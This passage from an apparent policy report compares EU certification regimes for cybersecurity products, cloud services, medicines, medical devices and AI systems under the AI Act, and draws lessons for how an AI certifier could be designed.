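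Even with this head start, the change was slow. ENISA drafted a first version in 2020, but the Commission did not adopt the scheme until January 2024, and the first certificates became possible in February 2025, 70 months after the EU adopted the Cybersecurity Act. EASA issued its first type certificate 17 months after its founding law was adopted. EASA was probably faster because its law created a director who could sign certificates, while the Cybersecurity Act created a procedure for making further laws.

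### Who does what under the EUCC

1. **Drafting.** The Commission asks ENISA for a scheme. ENISA prepares it with a working group of outside experts, and the national authorities give their opinion through a joint body, the European Cybersecurity Certification Group. The Commission then adopts the scheme as law, after a vote by representatives of the member states.
2. **Applying.** A manufacturer can go to a certification body anywhere in the EU. It cannot certify itself, because the EUCC rules out self-assessment.
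3. **Testing.** An accredited laboratory examines the product and its documents and tries to break its security.
4. **Certifying.** A certification body, which must work independently of the laboratory, reviews the results and issues a certificate for up to five years. It can be a public agency or a private company.
5. **Supervising.** Each country's national cybersecurity certification authority monitors the laboratories, the certification bodies and the companies that hold certificates.
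6. **Checking the checkers.** Certification bodies that work at the "high" assurance level assess one another. Separately, the national authorities review one another at least once every five years.

The EUCC replaces the seven levels with two, "substantial" and "high". A laboratory or certification body needs accreditation for either. For "high" it also needs authorisation from its national authority, which must check that a laboratory can judge how well a product resists attackers with significant skills and resources. So states kept control over who may do the most sensitive work. This is understandable, since the people who know most about breaking chips often work for, or close to, a country's security services.

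The regulation also normally allows the highest grades of testing only where the national authorities have endorsed a specific evaluation method. Smart cards and devices with security boxes have had such methods for years, but most other products have none. An AI scheme with the same rule would start with hardly any certificates at its top level, because evaluators have not agreed on a comparable method for attacking AI models. This would frustrate developers, but it would also stop a certifier from promising more than its tests can support.

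A weak national authority is again a risk, because manufacturers can choose their certification body. Under the Cybersecurity Act, national authorities review each other, with the Commission taking part, and their joint group can respond to a bad result with guidelines or recommendations. These reviews are compulsory, unlike the JAA's visits, but the sanctions that follow directly from them are weaker than those that back EASA's inspections. The Commission could still take a state to court for breaking EU law.

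Certificates also have to remain accurate after a product goes on sale. A company that holds a certificate and learns of a possible vulnerability must analyse it and, if attackers could exploit it, report to the certification body, which informs the national authority. If the product may no longer comply, the certification body can suspend the certificate while it investigates. Suspension limits how the company may promote the product but does not cancel the certificate. The company must tell its customers, and ENISA publishes the suspension on its website. Suspension is more flexible than withdrawal, and AI systems would probably need something like it, since users may find a new flaw in a model every few weeks.

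### Problems in the changeover

The 2024 regulation referred to the international standards without saying which version applied. The Commission corrected this in December 2024, about ten weeks before the scheme opened, and allowed certification bodies to keep using the previous version until the end of 2027.

Attack methods raise a similar difficulty. Under Common Criteria, laboratories are supposed to use the most recent methods for judging how hard a product is to break, but a new method becomes binding under the EUCC only when the Commission amends the regulation. ENISA advises using the latest drafts for smart cards and security boxes "even before they become formally applicable". The temporary lag between best practice and the legal text is a smaller version of the gap that opened between the JAA's codes and EU law. It is less damaging here because the drafts are public and the same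 experts write and apply them.

**Recognition outside the EU** was harder to settle, because the CCRA's members are national agencies and the EU is not a member. A promise by Japan to accept certificates from Germany's BSI under the old rules, for example, did not cover certificates from a private company in another member state under a new EU law. In March 2025 the CCRA's members adopted a compromise. According to ENISA, the other members treat EUCC certificates as they did before if they come from a public body that already had the right to issue CCRA certificates. If a private body issues the certificate, the national authority must also oversee that particular certification. The Netherlands, where private firms were already certifying under government supervision, served as a model.

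ENISA calls this a short-term solution, and full mutual recognition does not yet exist. In the other direction, EU countries that belong to the CCRA still accept its certificates. The EU eventually wants its own agreements with other countries to replace those made by member states. In aviation, the EU had EASA act on behalf of member states in dealings with other countries, but ENISA cannot do the same because it has no certificates of its own.

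**Site certificates** have no EU-wide status of their own, because the EUCC provides certificates only for products and protection profiles. The security of a chip depends partly on the factory, where an employee could steal a design or a secret key. A chip maker may use the same plant for dozens of products, so agencies such as the BSI let it have the site certified once and reuse the result. The EUCC's supporting documents include minimum security requirements for sites, so evaluators can still work to a common text. But the value of a site certificate depends on whether the laboratory and certification body handling the next product agree to rely on it.

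Much of the saving from SOG-IS came from reusing work in this way. Similarly, an AI auditor who had examined a developer's security and testing procedures would want to rely on that work for each new model, but a scheme that certified only models would have no place to record it.

### A cloud certificate and protection from foreign law

ENISA's next big task caused a much larger dispute. In December 2019 the Commission asked it for a scheme to certify cloud services, which let customers rent computing power and storage over the internet. The European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS) was meant to be a technical scheme like the EUCC, with several levels of assurance.

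American companies dominate the European cloud market. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Frankfurt. A provider with excellent encryption and well-trained guards could still have to comply. France had already addressed this problem in SecNumCloud, a national cloud certificate run by ANSSI.

In July 2021 France, joined by Germany, Italy and Spain, asked ENISA's working group to extend French requirements to the whole EU. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the proposal added four criteria for the "high" level, including immunity from foreign law and keeping data and operations inside the EU. Germany later reserved its position.

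ENISA at first went along with the French side. In May 2023 a leaked draft limited the highest level to services "operated only by companies based in the EU", with their global headquarters in a member state. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not have met that condition, regardless of their security. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Oceans Apart* (2023) describes a working group meeting on 26 May at which the Commission strongly defended the draft. Several states, led by the Netherlands, resisted it and asked for an economic impact study. France reportedly preferred the previous version, and Germany, whose support could have decided the matter, stayed silent.

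The EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, counts twelve member states in the Dutch-led opposition. US companies and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU also objected, partly to the secrecy of the drafting. Many European cloud providers supported the clause.

#### Was ownership a security question?

Supporters of the clause had a sound argument about risk. A foreign court order could expose confidential medical records or defence data, and testing the provider's firewalls does not measure that risk. A group of European cloud providers and users, whose statement appeared in Global Security Mag's *EUCS* (2024), wanted harmonised requirements at the highest level to protect the most sensitive data from unlawful access. They pointed out that the scheme was voluntary, so providers could sell cloud services without meeting these conditions.

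Opponents answered that a certificate should reward good security whatever a company's nationality. Project DISCO (2024), a technology lobby's blog, called the clause discriminatory and listed German industry, European banks, clearing houses, insurers and start-ups among its critics. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted that governments could later make the voluntary requirements mandatory. If regulators or public buyers began to demand the "high" certificate, a bank might have to leave a service that it already used and trusted.

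European providers would have gained customers from the clause and American ones would have lost them, but the legal risk was real. The headquarters rule was a blunt way to deal with that risk, because it treated every non-EU country alike and gave no credit for technical protection, such as encryption with keys that only the customer holds. Such protection does not remove the risk entirely, though, because it works better for stored data than for data the provider has to process.

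Checking where a company has its headquarters takes minutes, but whether Europe should accept the risk of American court orders, given the consequences for its banks and its relations with Washington, is a political choice that a laboratory could not make. The EU had put that choice into a technical scheme that ENISA drafted with experts and that the Commission would adopt through a committee.

#### Why dropping the clause did not end the dispute

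Early in 2024 Belgium, which held the presidency of the Council, brokered a compromise. A March draft separated the immunity conditions from the security requirements, so non-EU providers could reach the highest level. Project DISCO says most member states supported it.

France still objected, and Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cyber certification scheme postponed once again* reports that its opposition prevented adoption on 16 April. Since the immunity conditions were gone, France was now trying to keep SecNumCloud as a national certificate. Under the Cybersecurity Act, national schemes covering the same ground would lose their effect once an EU cloud scheme applied. France would then have lost its stricter rule at home, after failing to extend it to other countries. Under an agreement like SOG-IS, it could have accepted other countries' certificates and kept its own scheme for the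 most sensitive data.

Replacing national schemes was meant to end fragmentation, but it also made compromise harder, because a government that could accept a weak common certificate alongside its own could not accept one that replaced it.

The national experts were due to consider the scheme again on 18 June 2024, but it was dropped from the agenda. According to Nordot's *Decision on cloud certification scheme delayed to mid-July*, the Commission had not yet told the experts how member states could add their own requirements. That month, 26 European interest groups urged governments to quickly adopt the version without ownership rules.

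France could not have vetoed the scheme alone, because the formal vote requires only a qualified majority. But the Commission seems to have been unwilling to push it through against a large state. ANSSI was also one of the agencies with the most experience of security certification, so a cloud scheme that France refused to support would have started without some of Europe's best evaluators. States with much of the expertise can have more influence over a common certificate than their votes give them.

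EUISS (2025) reported in November 2025 that divisions between member states had stalled the scheme and delayed other digital policies. In January 2026, six years after requesting the scheme, the Commission still said that political and technical difficulties were holding it up.

The Commission has since proposed dealing with sovereignty in a different law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it presented on 3 June 2026. The proposal includes a sovereignty framework with four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. This would take the ownership question out of the security certificate and might in principle let the technical scheme go ahead, but the dispute continues. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. Irion and Warso, in *The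 Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), argue instead that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce Europe's reliance on a few foreign providers.

An AI certifier could face the same argument soon after it opens, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. A government might accept that a foreign model had passed every safety test but still not want its ministries to depend on a company that another government can give orders to.

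### The proposal to replace the Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new law to replace the 2019 Act. It admitted in the explanatory memorandum, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), that implementation of the certification framework had stalled. An evaluation completed in December 2024 had found that the framework still had more potential than practical impact, with one scheme recently in operation. The evaluation attributed this to slow procedures, the argument over data sovereignty, the difficulty of turning technical drafts into legal texts, and a shortage of specialists that made it hard for ENISA to fill posts. A scheme for 5G mobile networks had also had problems.

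The evidence on certification was fairly thin, with 13 of the 65 interviews focusing mainly on it and 70 of the 209 survey replies covering it. But the main finding could be checked without a survey, by counting the schemes.

The proposal would change several things.

- **Deadlines.** ENISA would have to deliver a draft scheme within 12 months of a request, and there would be time limits for the steps that follow.
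- **Maintenance.** ENISA would keep adopted schemes up to date under a formal procedure, and could write technical specifications to support them.
- **Scope.** A scheme could certify an organisation's overall "cyber posture" as well as products, services and processes.
- **Legal value.** A certificate could create a presumption that its holder complies with other EU security laws, so that a firm would not have to prove the same thing twice.

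The deadline for ENISA applies to drafting, the part of the process that went best. ENISA had a first draft of the EUCC within about a year, but the scheme then took more than three years to become law. The later time limits are more useful, though no deadline would have made France and the Netherlands agree about American cloud providers. The maintenance procedure looks like the best of the technical changes because it addresses the gap between the law and the laboratories' current methods.

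Certification would remain voluntary, although the Commission considered making "cyber posture" certificates compulsory for essential organisations in certain circumstances. The presumption of compliance may be enough to persuade firms to apply, since a certificate could save them from several separate audits. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) argued in *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) that the proposal does too little to streamline certification schemes.

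Under the proposal, ENISA would receive an average of €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, 81.5% more than its 2025 budget, and 118 additional posts. The proposal also introduces fees, including one for helping to maintain schemes, but the Commission expects them to bring in about €18.5 million in total over the seven years, roughly 5% of ENISA's budget. An agency that drafts rules and leaves certification to others, unlike EASA, has no applicants to bill, so it has to rely on taxpayers.

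#### Naming countries

The largest new element in the Commission's proposal is a procedure, largely separate from certification, for risks that no product test can detect, such as a supplier's ties to a hostile government. The Commission could designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern, after which suppliers established in that country or controlled from it could lose access to critical networks. Mobile operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment within 36 months, at an estimated cost of €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year.

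This would give the political decision to an institution with the authority to take it, which the cloud scheme had failed to do. But member states did not want to use such a power openly. According to a Politico report from late November 2026, relayed by Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) and other outlets, they had dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. The EU would instead assess individual companies and could still ban their equipment, including Huawei's. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) quotes no government directly, but reports that the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change and that the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis criticised it. Governments also want a more flexible deadline than 36 months, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove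 risky suppliers*.

The proposal is still some way from becoming law. In May 2026, the Council's presidency reported on the negotiations between governments. In Parliament, the industry committee is handling the file. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* says Parliament's researchers found the case for reform strong but the Commission's analysis incomplete. *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) gives a provisional timetable in which the committee votes in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text, and the 2019 Act stays in force until they do.

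## Do medicines and medical devices show the same pattern?

EASA expected to stop depending on national experts within about four years, but two decades later it still contracts out some certification work. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which opened in 1995, has always expected to depend on national experts. National authorities supply the scientists who assess new medicines, and EMA organises their work.

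Medical devices, from pacemakers to breast implants, also come under EU law, but no EU agency approves them. Manufacturers get certificates from notified bodies, which national authorities designate and supervise. A certificate from any one of them lets a manufacturer sell throughout the EU, so devices are a good test of the weakest-authority problem.

### How a new medicine gets a single approval

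Companies must use EMA's centralised procedure for biotechnology medicines and for new substances against diseases such as cancer, diabetes and HIV. They may choose it for other important innovations.

1. **Preparation.** EMA's committee for human medicines has one member from each EU country and a few additional experts. It appoints two members from different countries to lead the assessment, a "rapporteur" and a "co-rapporteur". EMA advises companies to meet them about seven months before applying.
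2. **Assessment.** Each leader works with a team of national experts, who examine the company's evidence that the medicine works, is safe and is well made. According to EUPATI's *Fulfilling medicines regulation during approval process in the EU*, a training text for patients, EMA has no senior assessors of its own and draws on a network of more than 4,500 European experts.
3. **Questions.** The committee sends the company its questions and stops the clock while the company prepares answers, usually for three months the first time and one month the second.
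4. **Opinion.** The committee has 210 days, not counting these pauses, to recommend approval or refusal. It looks for consensus and otherwise votes. A company that disagrees can ask for a re-examination.
5. **Decision.** The European Commission grants the authorisation, which is valid in every member state. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein give it effect through their own legal acts.

According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, an assessment usually takes about a year. The Commission then has up to 67 days to decide, as GMP Compliance's *What should you know about EU and US Drug Approval?* explains. It almost always follows the advice of EMA's committee, so this step adds little scientific scrutiny. But because the Commission makes the decision and EMA only gives an opinion, the procedure avoids the Meroni argument over how much power an EU agency may hold.

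The Commission's final decision on a medicine could soon take less time. *New regulations for the centralised procedure* (Berntgen, 2024) describes the Commission's proposal to cut that decision from 67 days to 46 and the assessment before it from 210 days to 180, which would save 51 days in total. Parliament approved the wider reform of medicines law on 25 November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026).

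### When national authorities approve medicines themselves

Most medicines in the EU, including most generics, don't go through the centralised procedure. A company that wants to sell in one country can apply to that country's authority alone. To sell in several, it has two closely related options under the EU's medicines directive.

If one country has already authorised the medicine, the company uses the mutual recognition procedure. That country becomes the "reference member state", and its authority sends its assessment report to the other countries the company has chosen, which have 90 days to accept it. If no country has authorised the medicine yet, the company uses the decentralised procedure. It applies to all the countries it has chosen at once, and one authority writes the assessment for the group. Under both procedures, each country issues its own authorisation.

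An authority can object only if it sees a potential serious risk to public health, and it must give its reasons. The dispute goes to a coordination group of national authorities, which has 60 days to reach agreement. If the group cannot agree, EMA's committee gives an opinion and the Commission makes a decision that binds every country involved. Countries that had already accepted the assessment can authorise the medicine in the meantime.

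JAA members could ignore a recommendation to recognise a foreign licence for as long as they liked. An EU medicines authority has to accept or object by a deadline, and an objection leads to a final, binding decision, so authorities have good reason to settle earlier. Countries outside the EU could agree among themselves on similar deadlines and limited grounds for refusal, but the binding decision depends on EU law.

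The company still chooses its reference member state, so it could pick one with a reputation for leniency. As a safeguard, the other authorities read the report before they sign. This duplicates some work, though much less than 27 full assessments would.

### Is permanent reliance on national experts a weakness?

For the centralised procedure, a company pays its fee to EMA, which pays the national authorities that led the assessment. The EU's fee regulation, published on EUR-Lex, ties the fees to both EMA's costs and the national authorities' costs. Authorities in all countries get the same payment for the same type of work. According to a Council statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European Medicines Agency*, lawmakers raised these payments above the amounts originally proposed to cover the full cost of the national work.

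Unlike EASA in its early years, EMA therefore knows in advance what it will receive and what it must pay out. But a uniform payment can cover costs only on average, so an authority in a country with high salaries may lose money on an assessment that is profitable elsewhere.

EMA still cannot make a national authority hire anyone. If several large authorities cut their staff, EMA would have fewer assessors to choose from, and it has no reserve of its own. But unlike the aviation authorities, which had lost responsibility for approving designs, national medicines authorities still approve most medicines, so they need assessors whether or not EMA calls on them. EMA also doesn't weaken them by recruiting their assessors.

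Brexit was a hard test of the network because the British authority had been one of EMA's most active suppliers of assessors. In 2018 EMA had to reassign more than 370 medicines to experts from the remaining countries, but the procedure continued.

Three decades of operation show that an agency can rely on national experts for the long term, provided the national bodies keep substantial work of their own and are properly paid for the work they do for the agency. An international AI certifier that took over all model testing from national institutes would not meet the first condition. The European record doesn't prove that this arrangement leads to better decisions than an agency with its own assessors would make, and Europe has never had such an agency to compare.

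### How a medical device gets its certificate

EMA's committee could not handle medical devices one by one. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, and the World Health Organization estimates that two million kinds of device are on the world market, including sticking plasters and heart valves.

EU law sorts medical devices into four risk classes. Manufacturers of most devices in the lowest class declare their own compliance. For the other classes, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews technical documents, in more depth as the risk rises. Once the body issues a certificate, which lasts up to five years, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

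| | Aircraft designs | New medicines, centralised procedure | Higher-risk medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the product | EASA and contracted national authorities | Two teams of national experts | A notified body |
| Who chooses the examiner | EASA | EMA's committee | The manufacturer |
| Who else reviews the work before approval | EASA, for contracted work | The full committee | Usually nobody, but an expert panel for some high-risk devices |
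| Who approves | EASA | The European Commission | The notified body |

The second row matters most because a device manufacturer chooses and pays its own examiner, and can look for one that is quick or undemanding. A medicines company also pays, but it cannot choose who leads a centralised assessment.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, spent years filling many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body, had certified the company. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions*, the fraud went undetected until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their audits in advance. An unusually high number of ruptured implants prompted the investigation.

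By early 2012, surgeons had put PIP breast implants into hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. The European Commission's scientific advisers found at that time that the data were too limited for firm conclusions about the health risk, according to a Commission press release.

PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was an experienced firm, and the law had not clearly asked it to do more. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by a German patient, that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits or test devices. They had to act only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Because announced audits were the normal method, another notified body could easily have missed the same fraud, and applying that method more uniformly would not have helped.

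### Inspecting the certifiers

In February 2012 the health commissioner, John Dalli, asked member states to review the designation of every notified body and to make sure these bodies could carry out unannounced inspections, GMP Compliance's *Medical Devices* reported. The British regulator reassessed all its notified bodies that handled the highest-risk devices, according to Clinica's *Are Class III notified bodies up to the job?*. In these reviews, each state still judged the certifiers it had designated.

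In September 2013, the Commission adopted a regulation that clarified the criteria for notified bodies and a recommendation on how they should conduct audits (EUbusiness, *Improving the safety of medical devices*, 2013). Under the regulation, experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing notified bodies. These joint assessments ran from December 2013 to January 2017, and the Commission expected 20 to 25 of them in 2014, according to a statement carried by EU Reporter.

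The joint assessments let outsiders compare notified bodies across countries. Progress on unannounced audits, one of the Commission's main remedies, was harder to judge. In June 2014, four years after the fraud came to light, notified bodies reported that they were making such audits or preparing to, but nobody had reliable information on the audits' number or effect, according to the Commission statement reproduced in WiredGov's *Restoring confidence in medical devices*.

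### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

In 2017 the EU replaced its device directives with two regulations, one for medical devices and one for diagnostic tests such as HIV tests. They required better clinical evidence from manufacturers and closer supervision of notified bodies, including joint assessments before a body could be designated. Existing notified bodies had to reapply, and devices already on sale had to meet the new requirements.

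The device rules took effect in May 2021 and the diagnostics rules a year later. The Commission described the number of notified bodies designated by then as "very low", and the shortage created bottlenecks. By December 2025 there were 51 for devices and 19 for diagnostics. Dividing 38,000 companies evenly among the 51 device bodies would give each about 745. The real figure is lower because many firms make only low-risk products, but each client may have dozens of devices to certify.

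Manufacturers were also poorly prepared, and hospitals risked losing devices they depended on. The EU extended the deadlines in 2023 (Council of the EU, *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage*). Subject to conditions, higher-risk devices with old certificates can stay on sale until the end of 2027 and others until the end of 2028. Some diagnostics have until the end of 2029. Patients may therefore still receive devices approved under the old rules more than eleven years after the EU adopted stricter ones.

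The shortage and the uneven standards have a common cause. The Commission's 2025 evaluation concluded that designating notified bodies took too long and varied too much between countries. These problems limited capacity and made supervision inconsistent, which led notified bodies to assess devices differently. Lawmakers planning outside checks on AI should count the approved assessors before setting a date for the checks to become compulsory.

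### What the reform would change

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed amending both regulations. Stakeholders had asked for more centralised governance, but the proposal leaves notified bodies under national responsibility and makes narrower changes:

- Joint teams of national, Commission and foreign experts would help monitor each notified body at least every two years, replacing a full reassessment every five.
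- EMA would support national authorities in coordinating their work, including on unsafe products and disputed classifications.
- Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would review them periodically, according to risk.
- Notified bodies would check fewer technical files for low- to medium-risk and medium- to high-risk devices, and could replace on-site audits with remote ones.
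- They would make unannounced audits only "for-cause".

The first change improves supervision, but the last is hard to reconcile with the PIP case. Random visits are most useful against companies whose paperwork looks perfect, and nobody had cause to suspect PIP until its implants began to rupture. An inspector waiting for a reason to visit would again have arrived too late.

The Commission estimates that simplification would save more than €3 billion a year, but it did not carry out an impact assessment. Companies and business associations sent about 61% of the 427 replies to its call for evidence, and consumer organisations sent one. The claim that costs will fall is therefore supported by much more testimony than the claim that patients will be equally safe.

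Governments broadly want stronger supervision but disagree about how to run it. The Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that several delegations questioned the cost of the joint teams and the role left to the national authority. Several also feared that lower fees for small manufacturers would harm notified bodies' finances.

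Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members, including TÜV Rheinland, earn money from those checks, but the PIP case provides some support for the warning. Parliament aims to adopt its position early in 2027 and must then agree a final text with the Council.

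### Does a common law protect against the weakest certifier?

The same EU law covered PIP's customers in every member state but did not protect them. It gave certifiers too little guidance on how to look for fraud, and nobody above the national authorities checked their work. The EU has since accepted that it needs outside inspection, but it still rejects a central certifier.

On paper, the medical device system can now act more firmly against a failing certifier than the aviation system can against a failing national authority. Under the 2017 regulation, the Commission can suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation if the responsible member state refuses to act, instead of having to proceed one certificate holder at a time.

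That power is hard to use when certifiers are scarce, because an inspector can credibly threaten to close a weak certifier only if the others have room for its clients. If the Commission closed one of the 51, its clients would join the queues at the other 50, and some devices could disappear from hospitals while their makers waited. Officials would have to weigh the certifier's poor work against the harm from a shortage, as the EU already did when it extended the deadlines.

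## How much of AI certification in the EU is already done at EU level?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses notified bodies, the same kind of certifier as the medical device rules. Some providers, the firms that develop AI systems and put them on the market, must have a notified body assess their product, and one certificate is then valid throughout the EU. But most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, and the developers of the most powerful models need no certificate. Supervision of those developers has moved to EU level, where the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office.

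### Who checks an AI system

The Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and others because they are safety components of products the EU already regulates. The provider must show, among other things, that it has managed the system's risks, used suitable data and made human oversight possible. Who checks this depends on the type of system.

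| Type of AI | Who assesses it before release | Who mainly supervises it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | The provider | National authorities |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it follows harmonised standards | National authorities |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | National authorities |
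| AI in aircraft | Aviation authorities, including EASA | Aviation authorities |
| General-purpose AI models | The provider | The AI Office |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. A firm that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

A general-purpose model reaches the market without an outside assessment. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity, according to *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024). The Act presumes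 systemic risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as having systemic risk, and the provider can contest the classification. Novelli and colleagues warn that the threshold is becoming outdated as smaller models grow more capable.

The provider does this work itself. The AI Office can check the work but does not approve the model, so it has no certificate to issue, suspend or withdraw. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. An aircraft maker has to convince EASA that a design is safe before the aircraft can enter service, while a model developer can release its model, and the AI Office must then find grounds to act against it.

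Once it has grounds, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

### What the "digital omnibus" changed

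The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay its rules on high-risk systems, days before most of them were due to apply. It did so because technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems were not ready in time, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
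|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 (older models: August 2027) | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay has a lasting effect because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt. If a provider sells the first copy of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without a conformity assessment until it changes the design significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

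The omnibus postponed these rules but also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. The office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the AI Office supervises a recruitment tool sold by OpenAI, while the Portuguese authority supervises one that a Portuguese start-up builds on an OpenAI model. The office is also responsible for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

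Member states kept the areas closest to their own responsibilities. For systems built on a provider's own model, these include critical infrastructure, courts, regulated products, and systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can review whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive but not whether the investigation is necessary. A company that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €5 million a day.

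National authorities can ask the office to look into a system it supervises, and the office must tell them within four months whether it will act. It must also notify a country's authority before it takes a system off that country's market.

The omnibus made the AI Office responsible for some conformity assessments. If a high-risk system under its supervision needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays it directly. The Commission can end the arrangement at once if the body does poor work. Medical device makers choose their own notified body, but here the Commission seems to choose, which would stop providers from picking a lenient one.

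However, the rule covers very few systems. Only biometric systems among the listed high-risk uses can require a notified body, and the office's responsibility for developers' own systems excludes regulated products. In practice, the rule will mainly apply to biometric systems that come from the company that built the underlying model or that run on very large platforms. No provider will need such an assessment before December 2027.

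### Too few people and unfinished standards

In 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

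Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two AI Office units responsible for compliance and for the most advanced models at 71 people. About 40 more posts are expected in 2027, which would bring the units to about 111 people if the Commission fills them. Fortune (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people, which is probably the same recruitment. Many of the office's other staff do not work on enforcement, since the office also promotes AI research and innovation.

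At about the same age as the AI Office, EASA had 153 filled posts and could also send work to the national authorities. The AI Office has no comparable network. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* considers it significantly under-resourced for its mandate. The article notes that the Commission team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had more people and years of experience with competition cases.

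Member states were further behind. Each had to name its authorities and a single contact point by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some of the other 19 may already have had an authority at work, so the figure measures formal readiness rather than expertise.

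Notified bodies were also designated late, which the European Commission listed among the problems threatening the original timetable when it proposed the omnibus in November 2025. The final law is meant to speed up designation. Bodies that already assess medical devices, lifts or other regulated products can make one application covering both the product law and the AI Act, if the product law provides for this. Codes specify which kinds of AI each body is competent to assess, so a body with expertise in medical images is not automatically allowed to assess chatbots.

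Product certifiers that have passed certain checks can also start assessing AI before they have a separate designation, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028. A certifier that applies on the last day will have about six months to get its designation before the product rules take effect. That may well be too short, since slow designation of medical device certifiers left hospitals at risk of shortages.

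Missing standards make the shortage of certifiers worse. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications also cover all the AI requirements. Until they do, the manufacturer has to go to a notified body, which has no agreed text to assess the AI against.

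Three private organisations write the standards. CEN and CENELEC work together, and ETSI covers telecommunications. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, describe a dilemma for the EU, which needs the experts' technical knowledge even though standards on discrimination or safety involve political choices. Their account draws on documents, public events and ten interviews, and most interviewees would talk freely only off the record. The EU acknowledges that it has intervened in exceptional ways, and it has joined working group discussions, especially about fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interventions could harm the legitimacy of European standards generally. Without them, however, private committees would decide how much discrimination a recruitment system may show.

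The omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. This should eventually spare firms from following two sets of standards, but it gives the standards organisations another task before they have finished the original one.

### The bodies around the AI Office

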